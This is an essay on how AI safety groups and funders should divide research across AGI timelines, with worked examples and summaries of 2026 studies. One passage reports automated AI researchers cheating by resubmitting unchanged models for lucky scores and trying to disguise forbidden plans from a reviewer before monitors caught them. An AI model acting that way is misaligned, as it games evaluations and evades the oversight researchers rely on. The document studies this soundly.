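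Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued about access to computing time. One expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI researchers do, so a research programme would need to win their respect. Another replied that outsiders can use publicly available models for their own research, as long as at least one leading company keeps selling access. But companies may keep more of their computing power for themselves once AI speeds up their own work. If progress became fast enough, a rival or an outsider 90 days behind could be working with a model a generation older.

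Two points partly answer Segerie, though neither gives a different number. Christiano expects a hurried and confused period, which suggests that even small preparations could save time when it is scarcest. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, pointed out that superintelligence could still be far off when something close to AGI arrives. The research might then have longer to become useful than a forecast of AGI suggests.

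### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two studies from 2026 gave research tasks to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covered ten problems that public tests can measure, such as deception, jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a small open model, ran about half an hour of training on one GPU, and checked the score. The rules barred them from seeing the test questions or copying a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

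The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved on the untrained model in a test that the AI researchers did not know about. Most of the gains held in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, after working for up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so the same budget pays for many more AI attempts.

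In a comparison directly relevant to Nesov's argument, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, but all the runs began with a review of the published literature. In a separate trial on sycophancy, AI researchers closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the review and 20.7% without it. That trial had only one run of each kind, but it suggests that published human work may help even when a specific suggestion doesn't. AI researchers also need less direction when they have a score to improve, and most foundational research has no such score.

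In a more realistic task, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise that same score, which covers only the ten chosen problems.

The AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. In eight attempts, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that the AI researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

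In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model of tabular data expects. An agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate GPU credits to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

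The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents gave up these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways.

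Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This somewhat supports the commenters who expected outsiders to have worse access.

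Company claims are harder to assess. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the claim.

A group could therefore already give a model a problem that has a good test, but would be unwise to give it a question such as "what is a goal?". However, six days of work by a 2026 model is only weak evidence about 2028 models, and Kirgis and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved the papers.

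### Delegating research that people cannot check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that handing alignment research to AIs could end in disaster even if the AIs are not scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree. Checking a proof is crisp, while judging what an experiment on a weak model implies for a stronger one is fuzzy. On some fuzzy tasks human judgement is consistently wrong. If developers train an AI to win human approval on these tasks, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people don't notice. Other sciences can often correct such errors later, but in alignment the developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

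Good individual papers can also add up to a bad conclusion if, like the six audits in the bumpers example, they share a weakness. Suppose people start with an even chance that the next model is scheming, and AI researchers then produce ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

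0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051,

or about 5%, which is roughly 50 times as high. AI researchers that share the same weights and training are especially likely to produce such papers.

The usual reply is that people can often check work that they could not have produced. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, people chose the tests beforehand and a separate program did the scoring. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study did not test whether they would recognise a good one.

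Checking also has to be accurate, and being easier than research doesn't guarantee that. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 results, of which ten are sound, and a reviewer accepts nine of the sound results and a fifth of the unsound ones. Only a third of the 27 accepted results are sound. If a stricter test still accepted nine of the sound results but only 1% of the unsound ones, about nine in ten accepted results would be sound. Breaking a large judgement into smaller ones may help, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and somebody has to combine them.

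Some foundational research is easier to check than the rest. ARC can compare its estimates with samples from small networks, which is how it knows that it hasn't yet succeeded. A reader can check whether Wentworth's theorems about gases follow from their assumptions, but must judge whether they are relevant to AI. A group could give AI the work that is easier to check and have its own researchers do the work that depends on judgement. It would then need to retain people who understand the subject well enough to reject an impressive but useless result.

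### Which research AI will automate first

Handing alignment research to AI will come too late if AI automates capability research long before then. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A capability researcher can change a model and measure the effect, whereas an alignment researcher has no safe way to see whether a very capable model would misbehave. Chen and colleagues' method worked because each experiment took just half an hour. Harder failures might appear only when a model works for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

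Capability researchers may lose some of this advantage. Once models can do tasks that last weeks, testing whether a new model does them better will also take weeks, unless researchers find a good shortcut. Many safety tests are short, and Chen and colleagues have already automated some of the work that relies on them. But no short test can show how a model would act if it had a real opportunity to take over.

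The parts of alignment research with good tests may therefore be automated at about the same time as capability research, while the parts that depend on judgement may come later. A ten-year theory contains a lot of work that depends on judgement. Anthropic's bumpers could help make early AGI usable for safety research, but developers would still have to choose to work on this theory over everything else they wanted done. A group shouldn't count on a long and orderly handoff to justify a project that it would otherwise reject.

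### When a small group should keep a long project

The project should address a failure that quicker methods would probably leave unsolved and that few other people are working on. Being more fundamental is not enough, because a fundamental project can still have no effect on whether a dangerous model is caught or corrected. Wentworth's idea of a bottleneck is a useful test. If the group can name three quite different alignment plans that need the project's result, the project's value depends less on any one plan succeeding.

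The group should also be able to say what failure within about a year would make it stop. For the theory of goals, that might be failing to find a proof for very simple networks by the end of 2027. If the group also can't explain what it learned from the attempt, it has good reason to end or shrink the project. If a project can't fail until its ninth year, its funder has to accept nearly all the risk in advance.

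The project should produce something useful before it ends, such as a definition that other researchers adopt, a test of whether an explanation is correct, or a clear demonstration that a popular approach can't work. One commenter on Nesov's essay thought the most valuable things to prepare for AI researchers were a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it will ultimately work. A group with neither has much less to hand over than you would expect from the number of papers it has published.

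Finally, the researchers should be much better at this project than at quicker work. Segerie's point about opportunity cost applies much more strongly to a mathematician who could improve a developer's monitoring next month than to one who would be a poor engineer. The right decision may therefore differ between two people on the same team.

### Writing the project up for a successor

A conventional paper usually presents what worked, but someone who has to continue the project needs to know what is missing, what has failed, and how to recognise success.

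| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each unsolved part, marked as ready to work on or still unclear | A newcomer can start on one part without understanding all of them |
| A test for each part that another person can run | Chen and colleagues' AI researchers did well when they had a score |
| Failed approaches, with the size and quality of the tests | A successor can tell a dead end from an idea that nobody tested properly |
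| How much evidence would justify giving up an idea | Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up promising ideas too early |
| Code, data, notes and the reasons for important choices | Finished papers usually leave out many of the decisions |

ARC has already divided up some of its work this way. Its researchers think mathematicians and physicists could each extend the estimation methods to the kinds of system they know best. ARC also runs a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its estimates for random networks. Its questions about real-world data still require too much background to give to outsiders, although the researcher who described them thinks ARC could separate out some smaller pieces. A group whose questions require this much background should spend time explaining them before it starts another proof.

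For individual experiments, the "mini-papers" in Chen and colleagues' study are a good model. Before training began, each AI researcher had to write down its motivation, related work, method, data and settings. A monitor compared this text with the code and rejected it if an important detail was missing. The researcher couldn't change the text after seeing the result, which made it harder to invent a justification later.

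The group can then test whether someone else could continue the project from the write-up. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI agents the notes and code from completed research projects and measuring how well the agents continue the work compared with people. A small group could remove its own latest result from the write-up, give the rest to a new researcher and to an AI agent, and allow each a week. They may not reach the same result, but if neither can work out a sensible next step, the project still depends on knowledge its authors haven't written down.

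## Dividing a small group's effort between projects

A group that has weighted the periods and valued its projects could put everyone on the project with the highest total. Few groups do, and people often justify spreading the effort as a hedge. "Hedge" has two meanings in discussions of timelines, and neither gives a small group a good reason to spread its people across projects.

### Two meanings of hedging

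In finance, hedging means accepting a lower expected return in exchange for a less variable one. A farmer who sells wheat in advance at a fixed price gives up the chance of a high price at harvest, but a low price can't ruin the farm. This can be worthwhile because a given sum matters more to the farmer in a bad year than in a good one.

Ord uses "hedging against early AI" differently, to mean giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their raw probability would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. This kind of hedging doesn't have to spread effort across scenarios. Someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance, and thinks work on it has four times the leverage, might move a whole team to the early scenario and make the results more variable. Ord's hedge is a leverage weight, so a group that has already weighted its periods for leverage shouldn't add the hedge as well.

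A group that wants to reduce risk as much as it can has no reason to spread its effort across projects just to lower variance. Suppose one project is certain to lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, while another has an even chance of lowering it to 18% and otherwise does nothing. On average, both leave a 19% chance of catastrophe. Many people would still prefer the safe project, partly because they would hate to spend years on something that came to nothing. The summary of Ord's interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, includes choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that maximises impact in its list of 14 mistakes. A five-year project that becomes obsolete in its fourth year may still have been the right choice, even if the researcher feels foolish.

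There are better reasons to spread effort across projects. The most common is diminishing returns, since the eighth person on a project usually adds less than the second. A group can also learn from a small effort whether a project deserves a large one. And some work is hard to restart once a group has dropped it, because the people who understood it have left. A reader of Ord's essay suggested always choosing the path that leaves the most choices open. That is sensible when projects have about equal value, but a group that never commits will finish very little before AI arrives.

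### Ten researchers and three projects

Suppose a group of ten people can work on auditing tools (A), a four-year research programme (B) or the training of new researchers (C). The table shows how much good one person would do on each project, in arbitrary units, depending on when AI arrives.

| Project | Before 2029 | 2029–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tools | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B: four-year research | 1 | 9 | 12 |
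| C: training | 0 | 8 | 20 |

The numbers are invented. Training scores zero in the first period because the trainees would barely have started work, and it scores highest in the last because some of them would have trained others by then. Unlike the scores in the earlier comparison between the deception tool and the theory, these scores leave out leverage, including neglect, because the weights already account for it.

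With the leverage-adjusted weights that Levin published in Multiplier, which are 44% for the years before 2029, 43% for 2029–36 and 13% for the years after, project A is worth

10 × 0.44 + 4 × 0.43 + 2 × 0.13 = 6.4

per person. The same sum gives 5.9 for B and 6.0 for C. If the group used Levin's weights from before the adjustment (15%, 45% and 40%), A would fall from first place to last.

| Project | Weights of 44%, 43% and 13% | Weights of 15%, 45% and 40% |
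|---|---|---|
| A: tools | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| B: four-year research | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| C: training | 6.0 | 11.6 |

The choice of weights therefore matters far more than refining the scores. If the adjusted weights are right and the group puts everyone on training, it loses about 5% of what it could have achieved. If the unadjusted weights are right and it puts everyone on tools, it loses about 65%. A group that gave the unadjusted weights even a 5% chance of being right should therefore prefer training. This follows from averaging over uncertainty about leverage, not from an aversion to variance. Tools could easily stay ahead in that average if their lead under the adjusted weights were bigger, for example because a developer was already waiting for the group's tool.

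### How returns change the division

The rest of the example keeps the adjusted weights. If each person adds as much as the one before, putting all ten on A gives the highest total, 63.8. An even split gives 61.0, about 4% less. With linear returns, then, spreading people across projects has no benefit, though the loss is small when the projects are nearly equal.

A small team's output rarely grows in proportion to its size. Suppose that n people produce v√n on a project where one person would produce v, so that four people produce twice as much as one. Total output is highest when the last person on each project adds the same amount, since otherwise moving someone to another project would increase it. That amount is about v/(2√n), so n should be proportional to v². For the three projects, this gives about 3.6, 3.1 and 3.3 people.

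| Division of ten people | Total with linear returns | Total with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 63.8 | 20.2 |
| Five on A, five on C | 62.1 | 27.8 |
| Even split between A, B and C | 61.0 | 33.4 |
| 3.6 on A, 3.1 on B, 3.3 on C | 61.1 | 33.4 |

A group doesn't need to match the calculated split exactly, because an even split and a split of four, three and three each differ from it by less than a tenth of a percent. At this point, the group would do better to consider who wants to work on what than to calculate further.

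Minimum team size matters much more. An auditing tool might need an engineer, someone who can train models, someone who knows how developers run their tests, and someone to maintain it. If every project needs at least four people to succeed, a group of ten can run at most two. Two teams of five on A and C produce 27.8, compared with 20.2 for one team of ten. Five on A and five on B would produce 27.4, so the choice of second project hardly matters. If the minimum were six, the group could run only one project.

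The square-root formula describes returns inside the group, where people wait for the same computers or repeat each other's work. Across the whole field, returns diminish much more slowly as a small group adds people. If 200 people elsewhere are already building auditing tools, and total progress grows with the square root of everyone's effort, the tenth person this group adds contributes only about 2% less than the first. Diminishing returns across the field therefore affect which project a group of ten should join, but give it almost no reason to join several.

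### Whether a small group should diversify or specialise

Ord said in his interview that the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for every plausible arrival date of AI, but that individuals needn't each cover them all. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't drop it because AI might arrive first. Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar view in 2015, preferring a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at early and late AI to one strategy meant to handle both. He also inferred from his models that neither scenario is worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. This favours following the opportunities a group happens to have.

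Comparative advantage strengthens the case for specialising. The three projects in the example differ in value by less than 10%, but one person may easily be twice as productive on one as on another. Suppose four of the ten people are mathematicians who would be twice as good as the average person at B (research) and half as good at A (tools). With linear returns, moving those four from A to B raises the group's total by about two thirds. A group with such large differences in skill should use them to divide its effort before debating weights.

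Managers' attention is limited too, even at large companies. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards and other work. In May 2026 it postponed part of a long-range security project from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for faster progress on more basic security improvements. It says it eventually achieved the substance of the project, but had spent most of the effort on prototypes and little on the matching physical security. A ten-person group with three projects would face such choices more often, and one resignation could end a project.

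The best argument for diversifying inside the group is that it can learn. Suppose there is one chance in four that B is worth three times as much as expected, and three in four that it is worth only a third as much. The average is still 5.9, so a group that must commit today would choose A. But if a short trial could reveal which is true, the group could move to B when it is worth 17.6 and stay with A otherwise. The expected value per person would be

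0.25 × 17.6 + 0.75 × 6.4 = 9.2,

which is 44% more than A is worth, before subtracting the cost of the trial. One person's time for a few months would be a small price for that. The gain disappears if the trial takes so long that nobody can act on the answer, or if the group is too fond of its current project to move.

Projects can also be less diversified than they look. If the tool, the research and the trainees will all end up at the same AI company, and that company falls behind its rivals, all three projects fail together. This shared risk doesn't lower the expected total if each project does its own separate good, but it does if the projects are different ways of preventing the same disaster, because each is then a weaker backup for the others, like the audits with a shared weakness. A group that wants a backup should look for a project with a different user, which may matter more than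 a different arrival date.

Ord's division of labour only works if groups know what the others are doing. If 20 groups of ten all use the first table and the same weights, each will correctly calculate that A is slightly ahead and specialise in it, assuming that the others will do something else. With square-root returns across all 200 people, the field then gets about 40% less value than it would from dividing them in the calculated proportions.

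If every group split itself three ways, the field would avoid this without any coordination, but many teams would then be too small to work. It is better for groups to publish their plans, including the AI arrival date they are planning for, and to check what exists before choosing. The *Shallow Review* helps because it gives rough staff numbers for some research areas. Funders can do more to coordinate than any single group because they see many plans at once. For a group of ten, one or two projects that suit its skills, with a little time reserved for testing another, is usually about right.

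### How Anthropic divides its research

Large laboratories have enough people to run many projects. The best-documented portfolio, in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is organised by how difficult it will be to make advanced AI safe, rather than by when it will arrive. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already nearly enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

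The company planned two broad lines of work and described what each would contribute in every scenario.

| Line of work | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to make AI safe | Helps developers train beneficial systems | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Its failure is a sign that the problem can't be solved |
| Better ways to tell how safe AI is | Shows that the systems are safe | Ensures that the remaining risk is low | Provides the evidence that persuades others to stop |

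This table has the same structure as the one for the ten researchers but uses words instead of numbers. Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it expected to have the most leverage there. It also wanted to use that research to raise the alarm if the situation turned out to be worse. It warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so good results alone would not justify dropping the work on measurement.

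Within the intermediate range, it expected to make steady progress on the easier cases by improving methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. For the harder cases, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which it called "a big, risky bet". The essay gives no probabilities for the scenarios and no staff numbers, so outsiders can't check whether the division of effort followed from the argument.

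How hard a problem is depends partly on how much time is left to solve it. A problem that needs ten years of focused work belongs to the intermediate scenarios if AI arrives in 2040, but if AI arrives in 2028 there is too little time to solve it, and evidence for stopping becomes more useful than work on a solution. A group that uses Anthropic's division should therefore ask which scenario it would be in for each arrival date.

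### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic still relies on parts of the 2023 essay. Its May 2026 research agenda for a new institute, which studies AI's effects on the economy, security and society, cites the essay's argument for working closely with frontier systems (Anthropic, 2026). But two of Anthropic's alignment leaders have since emphasized different things.

Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that scenarios where alignment is hard still deserve substantial probability, although he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. At the start of 2024, he put the chance of catastrophe from training models on long tasks that reward gathering resources and power at 20–25%. He thinks developers had barely begun this kind of training, so the good behaviour of current models is little evidence about its risks. He lists nine research directions, from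 interpretability and control to predicting how training will generalise. He wants AI to take over most of this work, but he expects that people will still have to do much of it when the hard problems arrive, and that there may not be time to do everything at the end.

Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He points out that Anthropic's models improved greatly during 2025, and that simple changes in training brought some kinds of misbehaviour almost to zero. He sees the task as building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, rather than aligning a superintelligence directly. That favours a more concentrated portfolio than Hubinger's. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, even though its oversight research concentrated on them for much of the year. According to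 Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike and Hubinger both accept that nobody has yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than humans. They disagree mostly about how much human effort should go into that problem before AI can help.

Leike also reports an informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers from late 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.5. They said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools, which would be one to two and a half people in a group of ten. The managers work at a company that sells these tools, and the poll didn't measure the tools' effect. Still, a group that hasn't budgeted for good tools may gain more by doing so than by spending weeks arguing over where its tenth researcher should go.

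Anthropic has also changed its published goals. *Previous goals* gives the full text of an alignment goal that the company had meant to complete by 1 October 2026. It planned to check a sample of its training data against the document that describes how Claude should behave, and to use interpretability to help assess the model's behaviour. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considers which goals would do most for alignment. The assessments had become routine, but the data check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and the company had tested its own arguments less thoroughly than it intended.

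The remaining dated goals concern security, misuse, monitoring of internal development, and policy. The latest is due on 1 July 2027, which fits Anthropic's view that AI could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic publishes these goals mainly to get many departments to work together to a deadline, and research with no clear end date is poorly suited to that purpose. The list is therefore not evidence that the company has stopped alignment research or longer-term planning.

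### How other laboratories and funders divide theirs

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists separate Google DeepMind teams for helping people oversee AI, interpretability, automated alignment research, causal models of incentives, risk assessment, protection against misuse, and loss of control. These teams are organised by method and type of risk. Several could be useful on almost any timeline, so the list doesn't show how the company weighs short timelines against long ones.

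Public and charitable funders divide their money in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with £15 million, invites proposals from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and interpretability. EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will mainly support technical safety and governance (including governance after AGI), along with forecasting and work that brings people into the field.

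When a funder organizes a call for proposals by subject, each applicant chooses which AI arrival date to plan for. If most applicants read the same alarming forecasts in the month before the deadline, the funder can end up betting heavily on early AI without having decided to. The funder could prevent this by asking each applicant when someone will first use the results, and tallying the answers before making awards.

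### Whether the field already leans towards early AI

Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on early AI, because he sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He isn't sure, since nobody can easily see the whole portfolio. Calls for work are also a poor measure of the work being done, because people may call most loudly for whatever they think is missing. Ord doesn't suspect the same of governments, academics and civil society, who he thinks should prepare far more for AI arriving early.

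Levin is not sure that the field's division of effort is far from his adjusted weights, but he and Ord may disagree less than this suggests. With Levin's multipliers, Ord's own forecast gives the period before 2029 a weight of 37%, compared with 44% in Levin's table. If the field spends about 40% of its effort on that period, both should be fairly content, and if it spends 70%, both should want it to spend less. They could differ about leverage, but much of the apparent dispute is about the share the field actually spends on that period, which neither has measured.

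A reader who agreed with Ord about broad timelines disputed his claim that the field is well hedged. The reader thinks too much effort goes into solving alignment and too little into delaying advanced AI. The earlier AI comes, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time. Many people study other problems AI will cause, such as how society should be run afterwards, but hardly any of their reports explain how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The reader's best answer in that case is to pause development.

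Ord asks how much effort is aimed at early AI, while the reader asks how much of that effort would work if AI did come early. A field could devote 70% of its people to early arrival and still be badly prepared for it if most of them were on projects with little chance of finishing. Moving more researchers into those projects, or into ten-year programmes, would not answer the reader's objection. The reader's argument depends on a pause being more achievable than a technical solution within two or three years, so it is much weaker for someone who doubts that governments would agree to a pause.

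Someone could test Ord's suspicion with a modest survey that records when the results of a hundred recent grants are expected to be in use, then compares the totals with a range of weights on short and long timelines. The survey would have to count some projects twice, since work aimed at early AI also trains people who can be useful later. Until somebody does this, a group shouldn't choose a project mainly because it has heard that the field leans one way.

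### Spending now or later

Funders can also save money for later years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. In the model, savings grow, research can lose value as AI changes, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

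Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, on which the first efforts achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last add little again. The funder looks for the spending plan that maximises

the sum over all years t of P(AGI arrives in t) × P(success, given preparedness in t),

after a discount for other catastrophes that might make the work pointless. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The table gives the average yearly rate for 2022–30, followed by how much better the best plan does than spending a constant 4% a year.

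| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25%; 38% better | About 18%; 18% better | About 15%; 12% better |
| Medium | About 30%; 39% better | About 12%; 15% better | About 10%; 12% better |
| Hard | About 35%; 12% better | 6–8%; 6% better | 5–9%; 2% better |

The last row has ranges because the essay gives different figures in different places. These differences don't affect the main result, which is that funders should spend quickly if AGI comes early. When AGI is late and success is hard, the best plan is hardly better than spending at a constant rate, so a funder needn't worry much about how fast to spend.

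Because the curve is S-shaped, the best plan depends on how much money the funder has. A rich funder can reach the steep part of the curve quickly and should spend fast. A funder with a tenth of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed should save until the steep part is within reach. In the model, if the funder could spend 10% of its money within six months of a warning that AGI is close, the expected result would be 36% better than with no warning. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand.

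Cook and Corlouer also considered a funder who expects AGI soon but thinks it is too late to affect an early arrival, and so saves money in case AGI comes later. Their model only occasionally supports this. It does so only if the chance of success is low now but could rise steeply within a few decades, other catastrophes are unlikely, and influence either stays affordable or matters little.

Several of the model's inputs are open to doubt. A reader of the forum edition of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought that a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower discount would slow the spending. The same reader asked whether the model was less credible because its spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI. This can happen when savings grow faster than the probability of arrival falls, but a funder would have to be very confident in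 the growth rate to follow such a plan. Cook and Corlouer themselves say that the model deals poorly with research that other people pay for, a weakness that matters most if AI arrives late.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI comes early. That maximum is roughly Cook and Corlouer's lowest rate. The essay says its model is wrong, though possibly still useful. In both models, earlier AI means faster spending, and a funder can rely on that much more than on either percentage.

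Events since 2022 have affected Cook and Corlouer's recommended spending rate in both directions. They published weeks before the collapse of FTX, which they had named among the important funders. Slower growth in funding lowers the recommended rate, though not to the level of spending at the time. Having less time until the median date raises it. A median date of 2030 was about eight years away when they wrote. The equal mixture of forecasts used earlier has its median in early 2034, a little over seven years after late 2026, so the first column of the table is now the closest match. If the other assumptions still held, that would mean spending 25–35% a year.

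Ignoring interest, a fund that spends 30% of its remaining money each year keeps about 24% after four years, while a fund that spends 5% keeps about 81%. If AI arrives at the end of 2030, the slow fund will have most of its money left and little time to use it, but the fast fund will need new donors if AI arrives in 2045. The model also describes all funders' money together. If the field is spending too slowly, a donor with 1% of the total can't correct that by spending at the field's ideal rate, and may do more good by spending nearly everything in the next few years.

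## Reviewing the portfolio as forecasts and events change

A group that divides its effort in late 2026 will see new forecasts, new models and perhaps new government policies before its first project ends. If it waits for the news before deciding how to respond, it will decide when everyone is most alarmed. It is better to write down beforehand which observations would lead the group to move people between projects, and to check for them on fixed dates.

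### What to fix in advance

The group can check each project's theory of change every three months and its weights for the different arrival dates every six. Between these reviews, only events on an agreed list should lead to a change. For the deception tool, the list might look like this:

| Observation | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| No testing team has run the prototype by the end of June 2027 | Find another user within a month, or stop |
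| The tool fails its first trial on models trained to deceive | Recalculate its chance of working and compare it with the next-best project |
| The testing team prefers somebody else's tool | Hand over the data and close the project |
| The weight on arrival before 2029 leaves an agreed range | Compare all the projects again |
| Developers accept a delay of a year or more, and outsiders can check it | Reconsider projects that were too slow |

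Somebody who doesn't work on the project should judge whether each event has happened.

A failed trial should change the estimate by an amount the group can work out beforehand. The tool started with a 0.3 chance of working. Suppose a tool that will eventually work passes its first trial 80% of the time, and one that won't passes 30% of the time. After a failure, the chance that it works is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.11,

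and the chance that the project makes the difference falls from 0.021 to about 0.008. The group should stop if the same people could do more good elsewhere in the time the tool still needs. The time already spent doesn't matter, which often favours a project that is nearly finished. A tool worth 10 units with six months to go yields more per month than a new project worth 20 units that takes two years.

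Researchers also lose some output when they change projects, so a small change in the forecasts shouldn't make them switch. In the example of ten researchers, auditing tools are worth more than training if the weight on arrival before 2029 is above 42%, with the later periods kept in the same proportion to each other. Suppose switching loses a tenth of what the new project would achieve. A group working on tools should then move to training only if the weight falls below 38%, and a group working on training should move to tools only if it rises above 46%.

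With Levin's multipliers, the equal mixture of forecasts gives that period a weight of 65%. Doubling the influence of AI Futures Project's forecast after November's news raises the weight to 70%, so this group wouldn't change its portfolio even after the most dramatic update of the year. A group that had relied on Ord alone would start with a weight of 37%. If it decided in November to give AI Futures Project equal influence, the weight would rise to about 67% and the group should switch.

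### Why the obvious indicators are hard to use

Many planners would like to use METR's time horizon as a trigger for moving researchers between projects. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By May 2026 the newest models had reached the limit of what the task set could measure, and METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable. If a set has only five tasks longer than that, one lucky success changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. A group that had planned to move everyone at 40 hours couldn't have relied on METR to tell it when models reached that threshold.

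In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update based on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Public models show only part of the progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, but would otherwise miss the acceleration.

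Companies' own figures vary with the method. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The benchmark estimate rose from 1.7 times, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times in METR's report. That rise shouldn't trigger a change to the portfolio, because the later figure's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the earlier figure.

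Outside evaluators can't yet fill the gap. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence that in an earlier review of several companies, her team had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment risk, and lawyers and press officers checked the answers before her team received them. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. In METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether their findings depended on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

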